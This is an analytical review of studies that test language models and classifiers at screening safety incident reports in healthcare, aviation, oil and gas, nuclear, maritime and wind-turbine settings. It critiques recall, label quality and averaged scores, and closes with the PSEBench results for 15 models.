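The ONS reviewers may never have opened the reports they missed. Their review seems to have depended on the "suicide" and "child death" tags on the website where coroners' reports appear, but about 70% of reports have no tag. The two searches may also have used slightly different definitions. Osian and colleagues let the model infer that someone was a child from clues such as a school year, and the ONS may have been stricter. The ONS has not released its list of reports, so nobody outside the ONS can check.

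The same test provides very little information about how many cases the model missed. The model left 4,177 reports unflagged, and the clinicians read 72 of them, or one in 58. If they found no missed cases, the 13 or so disagreements were all false alarms, and about 59 of the flagged reports were real cases. By the rule of three, there could still be about 174 missed cases among the unflagged reports, so the model's recall could be as low as 25%. If they found one missed case, the best estimate would be 58 missed cases in total and a recall of about 51%. To rule out a recall below 90%, they would have had to read about 1,450 unflagged reports and find no missed cases.

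These calculations also assume that the 72 unflagged reports were a random sample. Osian and colleagues call their sample "decoy-boosted", which may mean that the lead researcher chose reports that resembled real cases. If so, the result can't be scaled up to the other 4,105.

### Moving a model to other hospitals

Beidler and colleagues tested whether a model trained in one place works elsewhere. They trained BlueBERT on reports from their own radiation oncology department, where a weekly panel scores each incident from 0 to 4 on a near-miss risk index. Unlike the Canadian labels, these scores can mark a near miss as severe. The researchers then tested the model on SAFRON, an International Atomic Energy Agency database with reports from more than 50 hospitals and other medical facilities.

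The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen non-severe one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. BlueBERT scored 0.81 on reports from its own department and 0.56 on the international ones. A simpler model based on word counts fell from 0.82 to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

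After further training on about 340 of the international reports, BlueBERT's score rose to 0.78. This retrained version produced the results given earlier, catching 18 of 39 severe reports when it flagged a fifth of the reports and 31 of 39 when it flagged half. A hospital that used another hospital's model unchanged could do much worse.

Some of the drop may come from a change in what "severe" meant. In the home department, the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as severe, which covered 15.6% of reports. In the international database, they counted every grade above "minor" as severe, which covered 34%. The model may have been correctly applying the old definition to reports labeled under the new one.

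Classifying reports by incident type seems to transfer between hospitals better than classifying them by severity. *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025) fine-tuned BERT, the model on which BlueBERT is based, on reports from an Australian state system. The model scored above 89% on F1, an average of precision and recall, when it sorted reports into ten incident types, including on about 6,000 reports from a separate hospital system. Severity may transfer less well because hospitals may differ more on what counts as serious than on what counts as a fall.

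The radiotherapy figures also look better than they would in a typical set of reports, because a third of the test reports were severe. With half the reports flagged, the retrained model caught 79% of severe reports and wrongly flagged 36% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 reports were severe, staff would read about 3,600 reports to find 79 severe ones. At the stricter setting, they would read about 700 and find 46. The Canadian model's results imply that they would find 77 by reading about 100.

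Several differences could explain this gap. Llama 3.1 8B is far larger than BlueBERT, and Chen and colleagues had about 14 times as many reports for training. The Canadian category also covers death and other substantial harm, which people usually state plainly. It is harder to tell from two or three sentences whether a mistake in a treatment plan could have injured someone. The radiotherapy result is also imprecise because the test included only 39 severe reports. Its recall of 79% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 64% to 91%.

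### How far raters agree

Beidler and colleagues also compared their models with people. In earlier work, 26 members of the department had scored 59 reports, giving 709 ratings. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.81 when measured against the committee's consensus. The word-count model scored 0.85 on the same reports, and the two versions of BlueBERT scored 0.76 and 0.74.

The models did about as well as the pooled ratings of individual staff on the 59 reports, which researchers had selected and edited for clarity. This doesn't show that the models match experts on ordinary reports, because the edited ones were easier to judge than what staff submit. Pooling the ratings also makes the staff look worse at ranking incidents than they are. If a strict rater gives a minor incident a 3 and a lenient rater gives a severe incident a 2, the pooled ratings put the two incidents in the wrong order, even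 if each rater ranks incidents perfectly.

Staff disagreed a great deal, 62% as much as they would have by scoring at random. This figure comes from their agreement score of 0.376, given earlier, which is Krippendorff's alpha, or one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Their scores also varied with their profession and their involvement in quality meetings.

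When harm is rare, reviewers can agree on most cases overall but still disagree about which ones were harmful. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs looked for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical notes. Across 3,447 cases, the reviewers agreed 92.9% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.12, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. Most cases involved no harm, so reviewers who nearly always answered "no" would nearly always agree. If both reviewers found harm about equally often, these figures imply that they agreed on only about one in ten of the cases that either considered harmful.

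The GPs and the study team agreed on 69% of another 335 cases. The GPs often saw harm where the team saw poor care without harm. This disagreement is awkward for triage, because poor care that has not yet hurt anyone may be exactly the hazard that needs fixing.

Raters can agree well when the question is concrete. Before they discussed their differences, the three clinicians in the coroners' study had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a report concerned a child's suicide. Clear definitions also help, but they take work to develop. In *Automatically Identifying Event Reports of Workplace Violence and Communication Failures*, Becker, Hwang and colleagues had three clinical staff label reports in six rounds and revised the definitions after each round. Agreement on physical violence rose from zero in the fourth round to 0.92 in the sixth.

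A hospital that wants to measure recall on severity could do something similar before testing a model. If its experts cannot agree on which reports are severe, the recall figure will depend heavily on whose labels it uses. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing cases with known answers.

### Sorting reports by topic

Other researchers have tested general models that follow written instructions, usually on narrower tasks than judging severity. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether reports from a Swedish region described medication errors. The model agreed with two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports, missed three medication errors and wrongly flagged five other reports. In one disagreement, it did not count chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, as a medicine, and in another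 it mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug.

Krifors and colleagues report three misses in 200 reports but do not say how many of the reports described medication errors, so recall cannot be calculated. It would be 98% if 150 did, but 75% if only 12 did, which is about the usual share in that region. They describe the test set as medication error reports, so recall was probably closer to 98%, but a hospital cannot assume the same recall across all its reports.

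Krifors and colleagues also let the model abstain. They had it answer each question three times and, after each answer, used a second prompt to have it criticise the result and answer again. They suggest accepting the answer when at least five of the six agree and sending the report to a person otherwise. This would catch reports on which the model's answers are inconsistent, but not those it gets wrong every time. They do not report whether the model's answers were split on the three misses.

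The researchers spent most of their effort on the model's instructions. When they gave the model examples labelled by ordinary staff, it agreed with the manual labels only about half the time, because more than 500 people had labelled the reports inconsistently. The results were much better after the researchers added experienced pharmacists' unwritten rules to the instructions.

*Accuracy of a Proprietary Large Language Model in Labeling Obstetric Incident Reports* (Johnson, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 370 reports from maternity units. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but the test method is still instructive. GPT-3.5 had to apply labels such as neonatal resuscitation supplies or lactation support, according to a summary of the study. A clinician applied 49 labels and the model applied 79. The model's recall was 85.7% and its precision was 53.2%, so it matched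 42 of the clinician's labels, missed 7 and added 37 that the clinician had not applied.

Some of the extra labels may have been correct. The clinician approved of the model's reasons for 48 of its labels (60.8%), but only 42 labels matched the clinician's own, so at least six of the approved reasons were for labels the clinician had not applied. Because only one person set the labels, Johnson and colleagues cannot tell how many of the 37 extra labels were the model's mistakes and how many were the clinician's.

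Becker and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 314 reports from a Pennsylvania health system, 42 of which described physical violence. With the best version of their instructions, the model reached an F1 of 0.80 for physical violence. That score alone is compatible with any recall from 67% to 100%, so the model could have missed anywhere from none to a third of the violent incidents. The instructions told the model to tag only what was "explicitly and undeniably present". This wording suits someone who wants clean statistics, but a hospital screening for hazards would also want the model to flag doubtful cases.

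The violent reports in this test were probably easier to spot than usual. The researchers built their collection around reports that staff had already filed as violence or communication problems, and nearly a third of the 314 reports involved verbal abuse or threats. By contrast, Tabaie, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Staff–Reported Workplace Violence in Patient Safety Event Reports*, identified violence of any kind in only 831 of 15,426 reports (about 5%). An assault mentioned in passing in a report about a delayed scan would be harder to spot than one filed under "physical abuse".

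### Causes, risk factors and rare categories

A hospital that chooses a model by its accuracy may get one that misses more risk factors than a less accurate model would. Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Is LLM a Reliable Risk Detector?*, asked five models, all since superseded, to identify risk factors in 115 Japanese reports about electronic medical records. GPT-4o was the most accurate, getting 81% of its yes-or-no decisions right, but it missed 37% of the risk factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less accurate, at 78%, but missed only 25%. Llama 3.1 405B missed the most, at 58%. Zhang and Gu had also reduced their list of risk factors from 79 categories to 21, partly to avoid rare ones, so these figures leave out many of the factors that would be hardest for a model to identify.

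*Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* (2025) describes a fine-tuned German BERT model that had trouble with rare categories of incident reports from a German hospital. It sorted 617 reports into four categories with 75% accuracy, but 72% of the reports belonged to one category, "organisation", so a program that always chose that category would have done nearly as well. The model's F1, averaged equally across the four categories, was 0.44. It rarely recognised reports about consent and communication, of which there were only six. Those six made up 1% of the total, and severe hazards are about as rare.

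Other projects use models to explain incidents that someone has already selected. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) used four models to analyse the root causes of 19 published cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula used Gemma-2 9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to extract events, causes and contributing factors from 10,063 Swiss reports. In the 100 reports they checked by hand, the model identified the cause correctly in 84% and the contributing factors in 72%. The figure for events is 92% in the abstract and 90% in the results section.

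In nine of the 100 reports, the model supplied contributing factors when the text contained none. It could also describe the harm but omit the decision that led to it. In one report, a patient with weak kidneys received a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, and then developed kidney failure. The model listed kidney failure as the event and the drug as the cause, but did not mention the decision to prescribe it. An analyst who read only this summary could mistake the case for an unlucky side effect. Denecke and Paula did not test whether the model could identify the most dangerous reports.

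### The studies side by side

Recall is hard to interpret without the share of reports flagged. Flagging half the reports at random would find about half the severe ones, so 79% recall from half the reports is a modest gain, while 77% recall from 1% of reports is a large one. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemma-2 and the models that Zhang and Gu tested are a record of past performance. The fine-tuned models are old too, but their results are still relevant because hospitals can run models of that size on their own computers, without sending patient data elsewhere.

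| Study | Task | Model | Prevalence in the test | Recall | Share flagged | Who set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rank severe reports | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1% | 77% | 1% | Hospital committee; reports never escalated assumed not severe |
| Beidler and colleagues | Flag severe reports | BlueBERT, retrained | 34% | 46% or 79% | 20% or 50% | Clinical experts |
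| Osian and colleagues | Find child suicides | GPT-4.1 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.7% | Three clinicians, for 144 reports |
| Krifors and colleagues | Find medication errors | o4-mini | Not stated | Cannot be calculated | Not stated | Two pharmacists |
| Johnson and colleagues | Apply topic labels | GPT-3.5 | About 3% of possible labels | 86% | About 4% of possible labels | One clinician |
| Becker and colleagues | Find physical violence | GPT-4o | 13% | Between 67% and 100% | Not stated | Three clinical staff, by consensus |
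| Zhang and Gu | Identify risk factors | Five general models | Not stated | 42% to 75% | Not stated | Two researchers, with a third to settle disputes |
| Denecke and Paula | Extract events and causes | Gemma-2 9B | Does not apply | Not measured | Does not apply | One researcher, with a second checking 20 reports |

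## Tests on aviation, oil and gas and other industrial reports

Outside healthcare, researchers have mostly asked models to identify the part that failed, the cause of an incident or the type of event. Few have measured how many dangerous reports a model would miss. The closest test used GPT-4 on records from nuclear power stations in Ontario. The model's recall on safety-related records ranged from 78% to 99%, depending on the instructions. Those records concerned worker safety, and the test did not separate serious dangers from minor ones.

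### Aircraft maintenance entries

Maintenance entries can be too short to contain the facts a model would need. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) studied 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display at GE Aerospace. Each repair had a customer's note describing the fault before the display reached the workshop, a technician's report written after diagnosis, and a technician's later record of the repair. The customers' notes averaged 50 characters, slightly longer than the researchers' invented example, "Display blanks intermittently in flight".

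The researchers trained the same kind of model on each text and had it predict which parts the workshop replaced. They scored it by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally across the four possible outcomes. The model scored 0.33 on customers' notes, 0.78 on technicians' reports and 0.91 on repair records. Always naming the most common outcome would score 0.15. Changing the model raised the score by at most 0.09.

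Most of these models were small neural networks of a type that predates language models, so a current language model might do better on the customers' notes. But it could only guess the diagnosis, because nobody had made one yet. Someone deciding which displays to inspect first has only the customer's note, so the 0.91 is irrelevant to that decision.

Some tests give the model text that would not exist at the time of triage. *LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2026) used GPT-4 or Gemini to sort 6,169 entries, mostly about Cessna 172 light aircraft, into eight fault categories. Accuracy was 90%, but the model read both the original complaint and the mechanic's account of the repair. In one entry, an engine choked and briefly lost power on departure, and the mechanic then found a fouled spark plug. The mechanic's finding makes it easy to choose "ignition system", but a triage model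 would have only the complaint.

None of the eight categories indicates danger, so the test could not measure recall on serious hazards. The reference labels are also weak evidence, because Gemini drafted them and the researchers corrected those they thought wrong. Any mistake the researchers missed would raise the score of a model that repeated it.

Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance Using Conformal Prediction*, trained and tested a classifier on 4,430 Service Difficulty Reports, which describe aircraft defects and go to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The classifier used word frequencies rather than a language model, and it assigned each report a code for the aircraft system or component involved, not a hazard level. On the most recent fifth of the reports, its first choice was the right code 50.9%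 of the time, and its top three choices included the right code 68.3% of the time. It did worse on reports from stations not in its training data.

The researchers also used conformal prediction to have the classifier give a set of possible codes for each report. The method is designed to include the right code at a chosen rate. They aimed for 90%, and the sets contained the right code for 91.9% of reports. This figure is an average over every kind of defect, so it does not measure recall on hazards. The test had about 886 reports, so about 72 sets lacked the right code. If 20 reports described one rare and dangerous fault, all 20 could have been among those 72.

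*Automated aircraft defect risk analysis utilising maintenance and pilot reports* (Scott, Steringa and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, fine-tuned language models on tens of thousands of reports. The models predicted the "risk" of each defect, meaning its likely effect on whether the aircraft could fly on time. Delays are a convenient label because airlines record them. The models were right 72% of the time, and 90% when the researchers kept only the more confident predictions.

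The length of a delay is a poor measure of how dangerous a defect is. Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked bracket during an overnight check and replaces it before morning. The flight leaves on time, so the report is labeled "low impact", even if other aircraft in the fleet have the same crack. A model could predict delays perfectly and still set this report aside, so neither accuracy figure shows how many dangerous defects it would miss.

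### Accounts of aviation incidents

Pilots and air traffic controllers write much longer reports for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme run by NASA. Two analysts screen each report, usually within five working days, and can alert the organisations responsible if they see an urgent danger.

*Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 9,984 of these reports. ChatGPT had to identify which of twelve human-factor issues, such as fatigue or distraction, had contributed to each incident. Analysts had also identified 61% of the issues it named. This figure is precision, so it does not measure how many issues ChatGPT left out.

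ChatGPT missed many of the issues that analysts had identified. It agreed with them more than 40% of the time on only four of the twelve issues. The most common disagreement was that ChatGPT named no issue at all, although analysts had classed human factors as the main problem in every report. These results are out of date because they come from GPT-3.5, a model that has long been superseded. The test also did not cover severity, since the same issue, such as fatigue, can contribute to a trivial incident or a near-collision.

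Older models that engineers still fine-tune, such as BERT, usually read at most 512 tokens, but three quarters of the reports in this collection had at least 747. Unless engineers split the text or use another model, the end of most reports is cut off, as with the longer radiotherapy reports.

Two people can also describe the same event differently enough to change a model's result. Ihshaish and colleagues trained models to recognise ASRS reports in which analysts had classed the aircraft as the main problem. They then gave the models a second person's account of 1,530 of the same events, and macro-F1 fell by 0.17 to 0.19. The drop nearly disappeared when the second account was about as long as the first. If the only report is a few lines from someone else, a model may therefore miss an event it would have flagged from the captain's full account.

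### Oil and gas

*An Industrial Application of a Large Language Model to Enhancing Asset Integrity* (2025), a preprint, compares two liquefied natural gas plants. At one, a GPT-based tool sorted entries from incident logs and maintenance systems into seven types of event, including leaks, equipment trips and activations of pressure-relief devices. The tool took 50 to 70 minutes, compared with four to five days for manual sorting. The preprint reports that it sorted 19,458 of 21,046 entries (92%) correctly.

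That accuracy figure compares only totals. The tool counted 3,576 leaks and the manual check counted 3,934, so the preprint reports 358 errors. But mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The tool's recall on leaks was at most 91%, assuming every leak it counted was real. If 300 of them were something else, recall was 83%. The tool also undercounted all seven types, so at least 1,588 entries seem to have ended up in none of them. In a triage system, people might never look at those entries again.

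The tool also used an industry standard to sort incidents into four levels, from major incidents down to routine performance indicators. The preprint compares the tool's results with the manual check only by type of event, so a dripping valve counts as much as a large gas release, and the tool's recall on serious leaks is unknown.

The preprint also credits the tool with improving safety. The plant that adopted it in June 2024 improved on every indicator afterwards, while the plant that kept its manual spreadsheets did not. With only two plants, nobody can separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the first plant. If the tool produced that plant's later figures, the tool's undercounting of leaks would also have looked like an improvement.

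Yule (2025), in *Revolutionizing Safety Log Analysis in Oil and Gas*, describes a project closer to triage, in which the consultancy Pontem Analytics worked with a large operator on 15,000 safety observations. One model matched each observation to categories, and a fine-tuned language model then gave it a priority score. Yule claims significant improvements in accuracy, but the published summary gives no figure for accuracy or recall and does not show whether the scores put dangerous observations near the top.

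*Extracting drilling risks from Daily Drilling Reports using Generative AI*, a paper by the oilfield services company SLB, describes using the company's own system to search for problems that drilling crews had mentioned in comments but logged as "OK". An engineer labelled 342 remarks by hand, and the model's answers matched the engineer's on 94% of them. The engineer then re-examined the 20 disagreements and found that the model was right in six, including three where the engineer had overlooked an event.

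Those three events are modest evidence that a model can help as a second reader. But nobody re-examined the 322 remarks on which the model and the engineer agreed, so any problem both missed still counts as a correct answer. The article also doesn't report recall separately for the most dangerous events. Its figures justify an independent test, which is still needed because SLB has a commercial interest in the system.

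Ihshaish and colleagues cite work by Valcamonico and colleagues (2024) that combines language processing with Bayesian networks to estimate the severity of process safety events at oil and gas production sites. Bayesian networks model how probabilities depend on one another.

### Nuclear station records

de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested GPT-4 on records from Ontario Power Generation. Any employee can file one, and the subjects range from injuries to late deliveries and missed training. The researchers drew 100,000 records from a database in which staff had already marked each one as safety-related or not, and 9,642 were safety-related.

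Their first instructions defined a safety event broadly. With these instructions, GPT-4 found 99.2% of the safety-related records but wrongly flagged 78% of the others. Staff at the company tend to mention safety in almost any report because managers use it to set priorities, so even purely technical problems looked like safety events. The researchers revised the instructions several times to reduce false alarms. The table converts three of their results to a stream of 10,000 records, assuming that 964 are safety-related, as in the full sample.

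| Instructions | Recall on safety-related records | Records flagged | Safety-related records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 99.2% | about 8,010 | 8 |
| Third version | 89.3% | about 2,870 | 103 |
| Fifth version, flagging scores of 70 or more | 78% | about 2,830 | 212 |

The second version is missing because its published figures are probably mislabelled. The paper gives a recall of 46.1% on safety-related records but describes the model as still flagging too readily. If 46.1% is the share of records unrelated to safety that GPT-4 correctly did not flag, the overall accuracy of 51.1% implies a recall of about 98%.

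If the samples were comparable, the fifth version, which De Costa and colleagues call their best, missed twice as many safety-related records as the third and saved almost no reading. Its advantage is that it scores each record from 0 to 100, so staff can lower the threshold. An organisation that compared the versions by accuracy would hardly see the difference, since the third was 78.9% accurate and the fifth 77.1%.

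From the third version on, the instructions allowed GPT-4 to treat a record as unrelated to safety if the potential harm was very unlikely. This removes trivial worries, but in a hazard screen it could also remove early signs of a rare catastrophe. The test would not reveal such misses because "safety" here meant injury or illness among workers, so a fault that mattered to the reactor but did not directly endanger workers could correctly be labeled "non-safety".

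The researchers also suggest a chatbot that would ask for the missing facts while an employee is filing a vague record.

Some designs filter reports before a language model reads them. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) describes one for finding events that could lead to an accident while a reactor is shut down. It prescreens reports by known patterns, and a language model then classifies those that remain. Misses add up across the two stages: if each kept 95% of the relevant reports it received, together they would keep only about 90%. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the reports lost in the first stage.

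### Near misses at sea and wind turbine repairs

The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) tested language models on reports of near misses at sea. It covers 19,161 near misses and hazards that eight shipping companies recorded between 2020 and 2024. Experts labelled a random sample of 200, and the project team compared several models' labels with theirs. The best set-up named at least one of the experts' causes in 83% to 94% of reports.

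Requiring a model to name at least one cause is a lenient standard. In one example from the report, someone moving a chair on a vessel's bridge bumped a switch, closing three watertight doors, which cut two electrical cables. The causes included carelessness, a control panel with no alarm, and cables run through doorways without safeguards. A model that named only carelessness would pass, even though the missing alarm and the unprotected cables are the hazards that need fixing.

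The Bureau did not measure recall. It used the models to pick out events with high potential for harm, such as falls from height and people going overboard, but it lists checking these selections against expert judgement as a future step. The reports may limit what such a check could show, because only 14% of records included what might have happened if nobody had stopped the event. That potential outcome is often what separates a minor near miss from a serious one.

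In one of the few tests of a fairly recent model, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 maintenance records from 280 wind turbines (*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*). Reviewers checked 800 records and approved 94.8% of the labels for the affected system, but only 77.5% of those for how the equipment had failed. They approved a specific failure label unless the record contradicted it, so a plausible guess could pass.

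The review also covered records for which the model had named no failure, so it could catch some omissions. But the 77.5% figure combines omissions with wrong labels and gives no extra weight to dangerous failures, so a cracked blade counts the same as a worn seal.

An earlier study by the same team, *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025), had no expert labels to compare with. It used GPT-5's answers as the reference, so GPT-5 automatically had a perfect score of 1.00. A model that correctly identified a problem GPT-5 had missed would lose marks for it. The researchers had some reason to distrust human labels. They cite a case in which two expert organisations labelled the same records, and their failure rates for some turbine systems differed by more than 300%. But agreement between models cannot show which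 answers are right.

### How average scores hide rare misses

Many of these studies summarise performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A miss and a false alarm lower this score equally, even though in hazard screening a miss can lead to a death and a false alarm may only add a few minutes of reading.

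Averaging across categories makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 maintenance entries fall into nine routine categories and one severe category, which has 10 entries. An average weighted by category size gives the severe category only 1% of the weight. Macro-F1 weights all categories equally, so rare ones count for more, but the severe category still supplies only a tenth of the score.

| | Model A | Model B |
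|---|---|---|
| F1 on each routine category | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Severe entries found, out of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms in the severe category | 0 | 9 |
| F1 on the severe category | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Someone choosing by macro-F1 would pick model A, which misses eight of the ten severe entries, over model B, which misses one.

The aircraft entries that Agarwal and colleagues used are just as uneven, with 3,454 about seals and gaskets and 50 about the fuel system. Their model's average recall across the eight categories was 78%, below its 90% accuracy, which suggests that it did worse on some of the smaller categories. That average could result from a recall of 95% in six categories and 26% in the other two.

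Malyi and colleagues cite a similar gap in work by Stewart and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to identify how equipment had failed. The model scored 0.81 with all the answers pooled and 0.62 with each category counted equally. The test set had only 62 entries, so a rare failure might have appeared once or not at all. SLB found that its models scored similarly when common drilling problems counted most, but their scores differed when every type of problem counted equally. An organisation choosing a model to screen reports therefore needs to know the recall for its severe category alone, and how many severe reports were used to calculate it.

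### What each sector has measured

None of these studies measured recall on reports that experts had judged to be serious hazards. The last column of the table gives the nearest figure from each.

| Study | Reports | What the labels record | Nearest figure to recall on serious hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dela Peña and colleagues | Aircraft defects | System or component | None; 91.9% of code sets held the right code |
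| Scott and colleagues | Aircraft defects | Delay or cancellation | None; 72% accuracy |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Light aircraft repairs | Type of fault | 78%, averaged over eight types |
| Ihshaish and colleagues | Cockpit display repairs | Parts replaced | None; macro-F1 of 0.33 on customers' notes |
| *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* | Aviation incidents | Human factors | Over 40% agreement on only four of twelve issues |
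| *An Industrial Application of a Large Language Model to Enhancing Asset Integrity* | Gas plant events | Type of event | At most 91% for leaks of any size |
| Yule | Oil and gas observations | Category and priority | None |
| SLB | Drilling remarks | Type of drilling risk | None for severe events; 94% match with an engineer |
| de Costa and colleagues | Nuclear station records | Worker safety | 78% to 99%, for any severity |
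| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Maritime near misses | Causes | None; at least one cause right in 83% to 94% |
| Malyi and colleagues (2026) | Wind turbine repairs | System, work done and failure | None; 77.5% of failure labels approved |

Aviation and maintenance researchers have mostly used existing labels, such as component codes, replaced parts and delays. These labels are plentiful and easy to obtain, but organisations created them to order parts, run schedules or compile statistics. Hospitals have an advantage because many already grade reports by severity, although Chen and colleagues and Beidler and colleagues still had to work with imperfect grades.

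Records from other industries could serve the same purpose. ASRS analysts decide which reports justify an alert, so researchers could test how many of those reports a model would have flagged. As with the Canadian hospital reports, a danger that the analysts overlooked would count as harmless. Gas plants that already sort incidents by level could publish recall separately for the top levels.

The maritime collection may be large enough for a useful test. If 1% of its 19,161 reports described serious hazards, there would be about 190. If a model found 90% of those, the margin of error on that figure would be about four percentage points, much narrower than in the radiotherapy test, which had 39 severe reports. The obstacle is the time experts would need to check the reports. The Bureau estimates that an expert can check all 24 fields of about three reports an hour, so checking the whole collection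 would take roughly 6,400 hours. Judging severity alone would be quicker, and experts could read only the reports that a model flagged and a random sample of the rest.

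## Tests on constructed cases with known answers

Researchers can decide on the right answer first and then write a report to fit it, which avoids much of the work of labelling real reports and many of the disagreements over labels. They can then count every miss, including those among the reports a model sets aside. They can also produce hundreds of examples of a rare event, or change one sentence in a report and see whether the model's output changes.

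### How PSEBench builds a case

PSEBench (Han and colleagues, June 2026) tests models on Minnesota's 29 reporting rules. One of the rules covers deaths and serious injuries associated with a medication error. It applies when staff give a drug despite a known serious allergy or other known danger to that patient, but not when nobody could reasonably have anticipated the reaction.

For each type of event, GPT-5.2 copied out every passage of the state's guidance that affects the decision. It then drafted "clause cards", each covering a group of cases that have the same verdict for the same legal reasons. Each card lists the conditions that settle the verdict and the facts that establish those conditions. People checked and corrected the cards. There were 45 cards for reportable events, 101 for non-reportable ones and 11 for events that the rules don't cover or on which they contradict each other.

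To turn a card into a report, GPT-5.2 first filled in specific facts, taking the setting and style from a real Japanese incident report. An automatic check compared these facts with the card, and then GPT-5.2 wrote the report. It then extracted the facts from the finished text without seeing the original list, and another check compared the two lists. The program dropped any case that failed the same stage three times.

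In one example, a patient's records showed a heart abnormality that made the drug promethazine dangerous, and the ordering software displayed a warning. Staff gave the drug anyway. About ten minutes later the patient had a cardiac arrest and needed three days on a ventilator. This event is reportable because the danger was already on record.

A second version omits the heart abnormality and the warning. The same cardiac arrest could now be a reportable error or an unforeseeable reaction, so the correct response is to request the missing information. In the ambiguous cases, the report contains all the facts, but the rules don't determine how to classify it. The correct answer is "uncertain", which would send the case to a person.

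The process produced 3,455 complete cases, 1,362 cases with a decisive fact missing and 257 ambiguous cases. Two patient safety experts jointly reviewed 30 of each kind. They agreed with the intended answer on 28 complete cases, 29 with a missing fact and all 30 ambiguous ones. Because the sample is small, the two disagreements on complete cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 22%. The questionnaire showed the experts the intended answer before asking whether they agreed, which probably made them more likely to accept it.

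### What the 15 models missed

Each model read the case and the rules, and could also send factual questions to a second model that had the facts of the case. All figures in the table are percentages. "Missed" is the miss rate on reportable cases, calculated from the recall in the study's appendix.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Missed | Precision | Asked nothing when a fact was missing | Ambiguous cases recognised |
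|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 2.9 | 91.1 | 9.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 1.3 | 85.6 | 16.0 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3 | 3.3 | 85.8 | 12.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 5.0 | 80.0 | 26.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 4.6 | 72.5 | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5 | 1.6 | 69.7 | 21.0 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 7.3 | 73.5 | 46.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0 | 18.3 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 6.2 |
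| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 9.3 | 63.1 | 33.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.9 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 61.1 | 3.8 | 44.2 | 98.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 60.5 | 3.7 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 24.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 | 29.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.3 | 3.8 | 37.7 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 45.5 | 9.9 | 36.4 | 99.9 | 1.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the most cases correctly, but GPT-5.5 missed fewer than half as many reportable cases. Judging from the published figures, about 1,500 of the cases were reportable, so Gemini missed about 44 and GPT-5.5 about 20. However, GPT-5.5 raised about 250 false alarms, compared with about 145 for Gemini.

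A person would still review some of the missed cases, because the benchmark counts an "uncertain" answer on a reportable case as a miss, while a hospital would send that case for review. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "uncertain" on about 108 cases that were not ambiguous. It missed only about 50 reportable cases, so all of its misses might have been "uncertain" answers that a person would review. GPT-5.5 wrongly answered "uncertain" only about once, so nearly all the reportable cases it missed would have been set aside without review.

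Most models tended to label doubtful cases "reportable", which keeps recall high but gives staff more harmless reports to read. MedGemma missed 3.8% of reportable cases, not much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it labelled about 76% of all cases reportable, compared with Gemini's 32%. In a stream of 10,000 reports with 100 serious ones, staff would have to read about 6,700 harmless reports at MedGemma's false-alarm rate and about 400 at Gemini's. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because the benchmark's non-reportable cases were designed to resemble reportable ones, and most ordinary reports do not.

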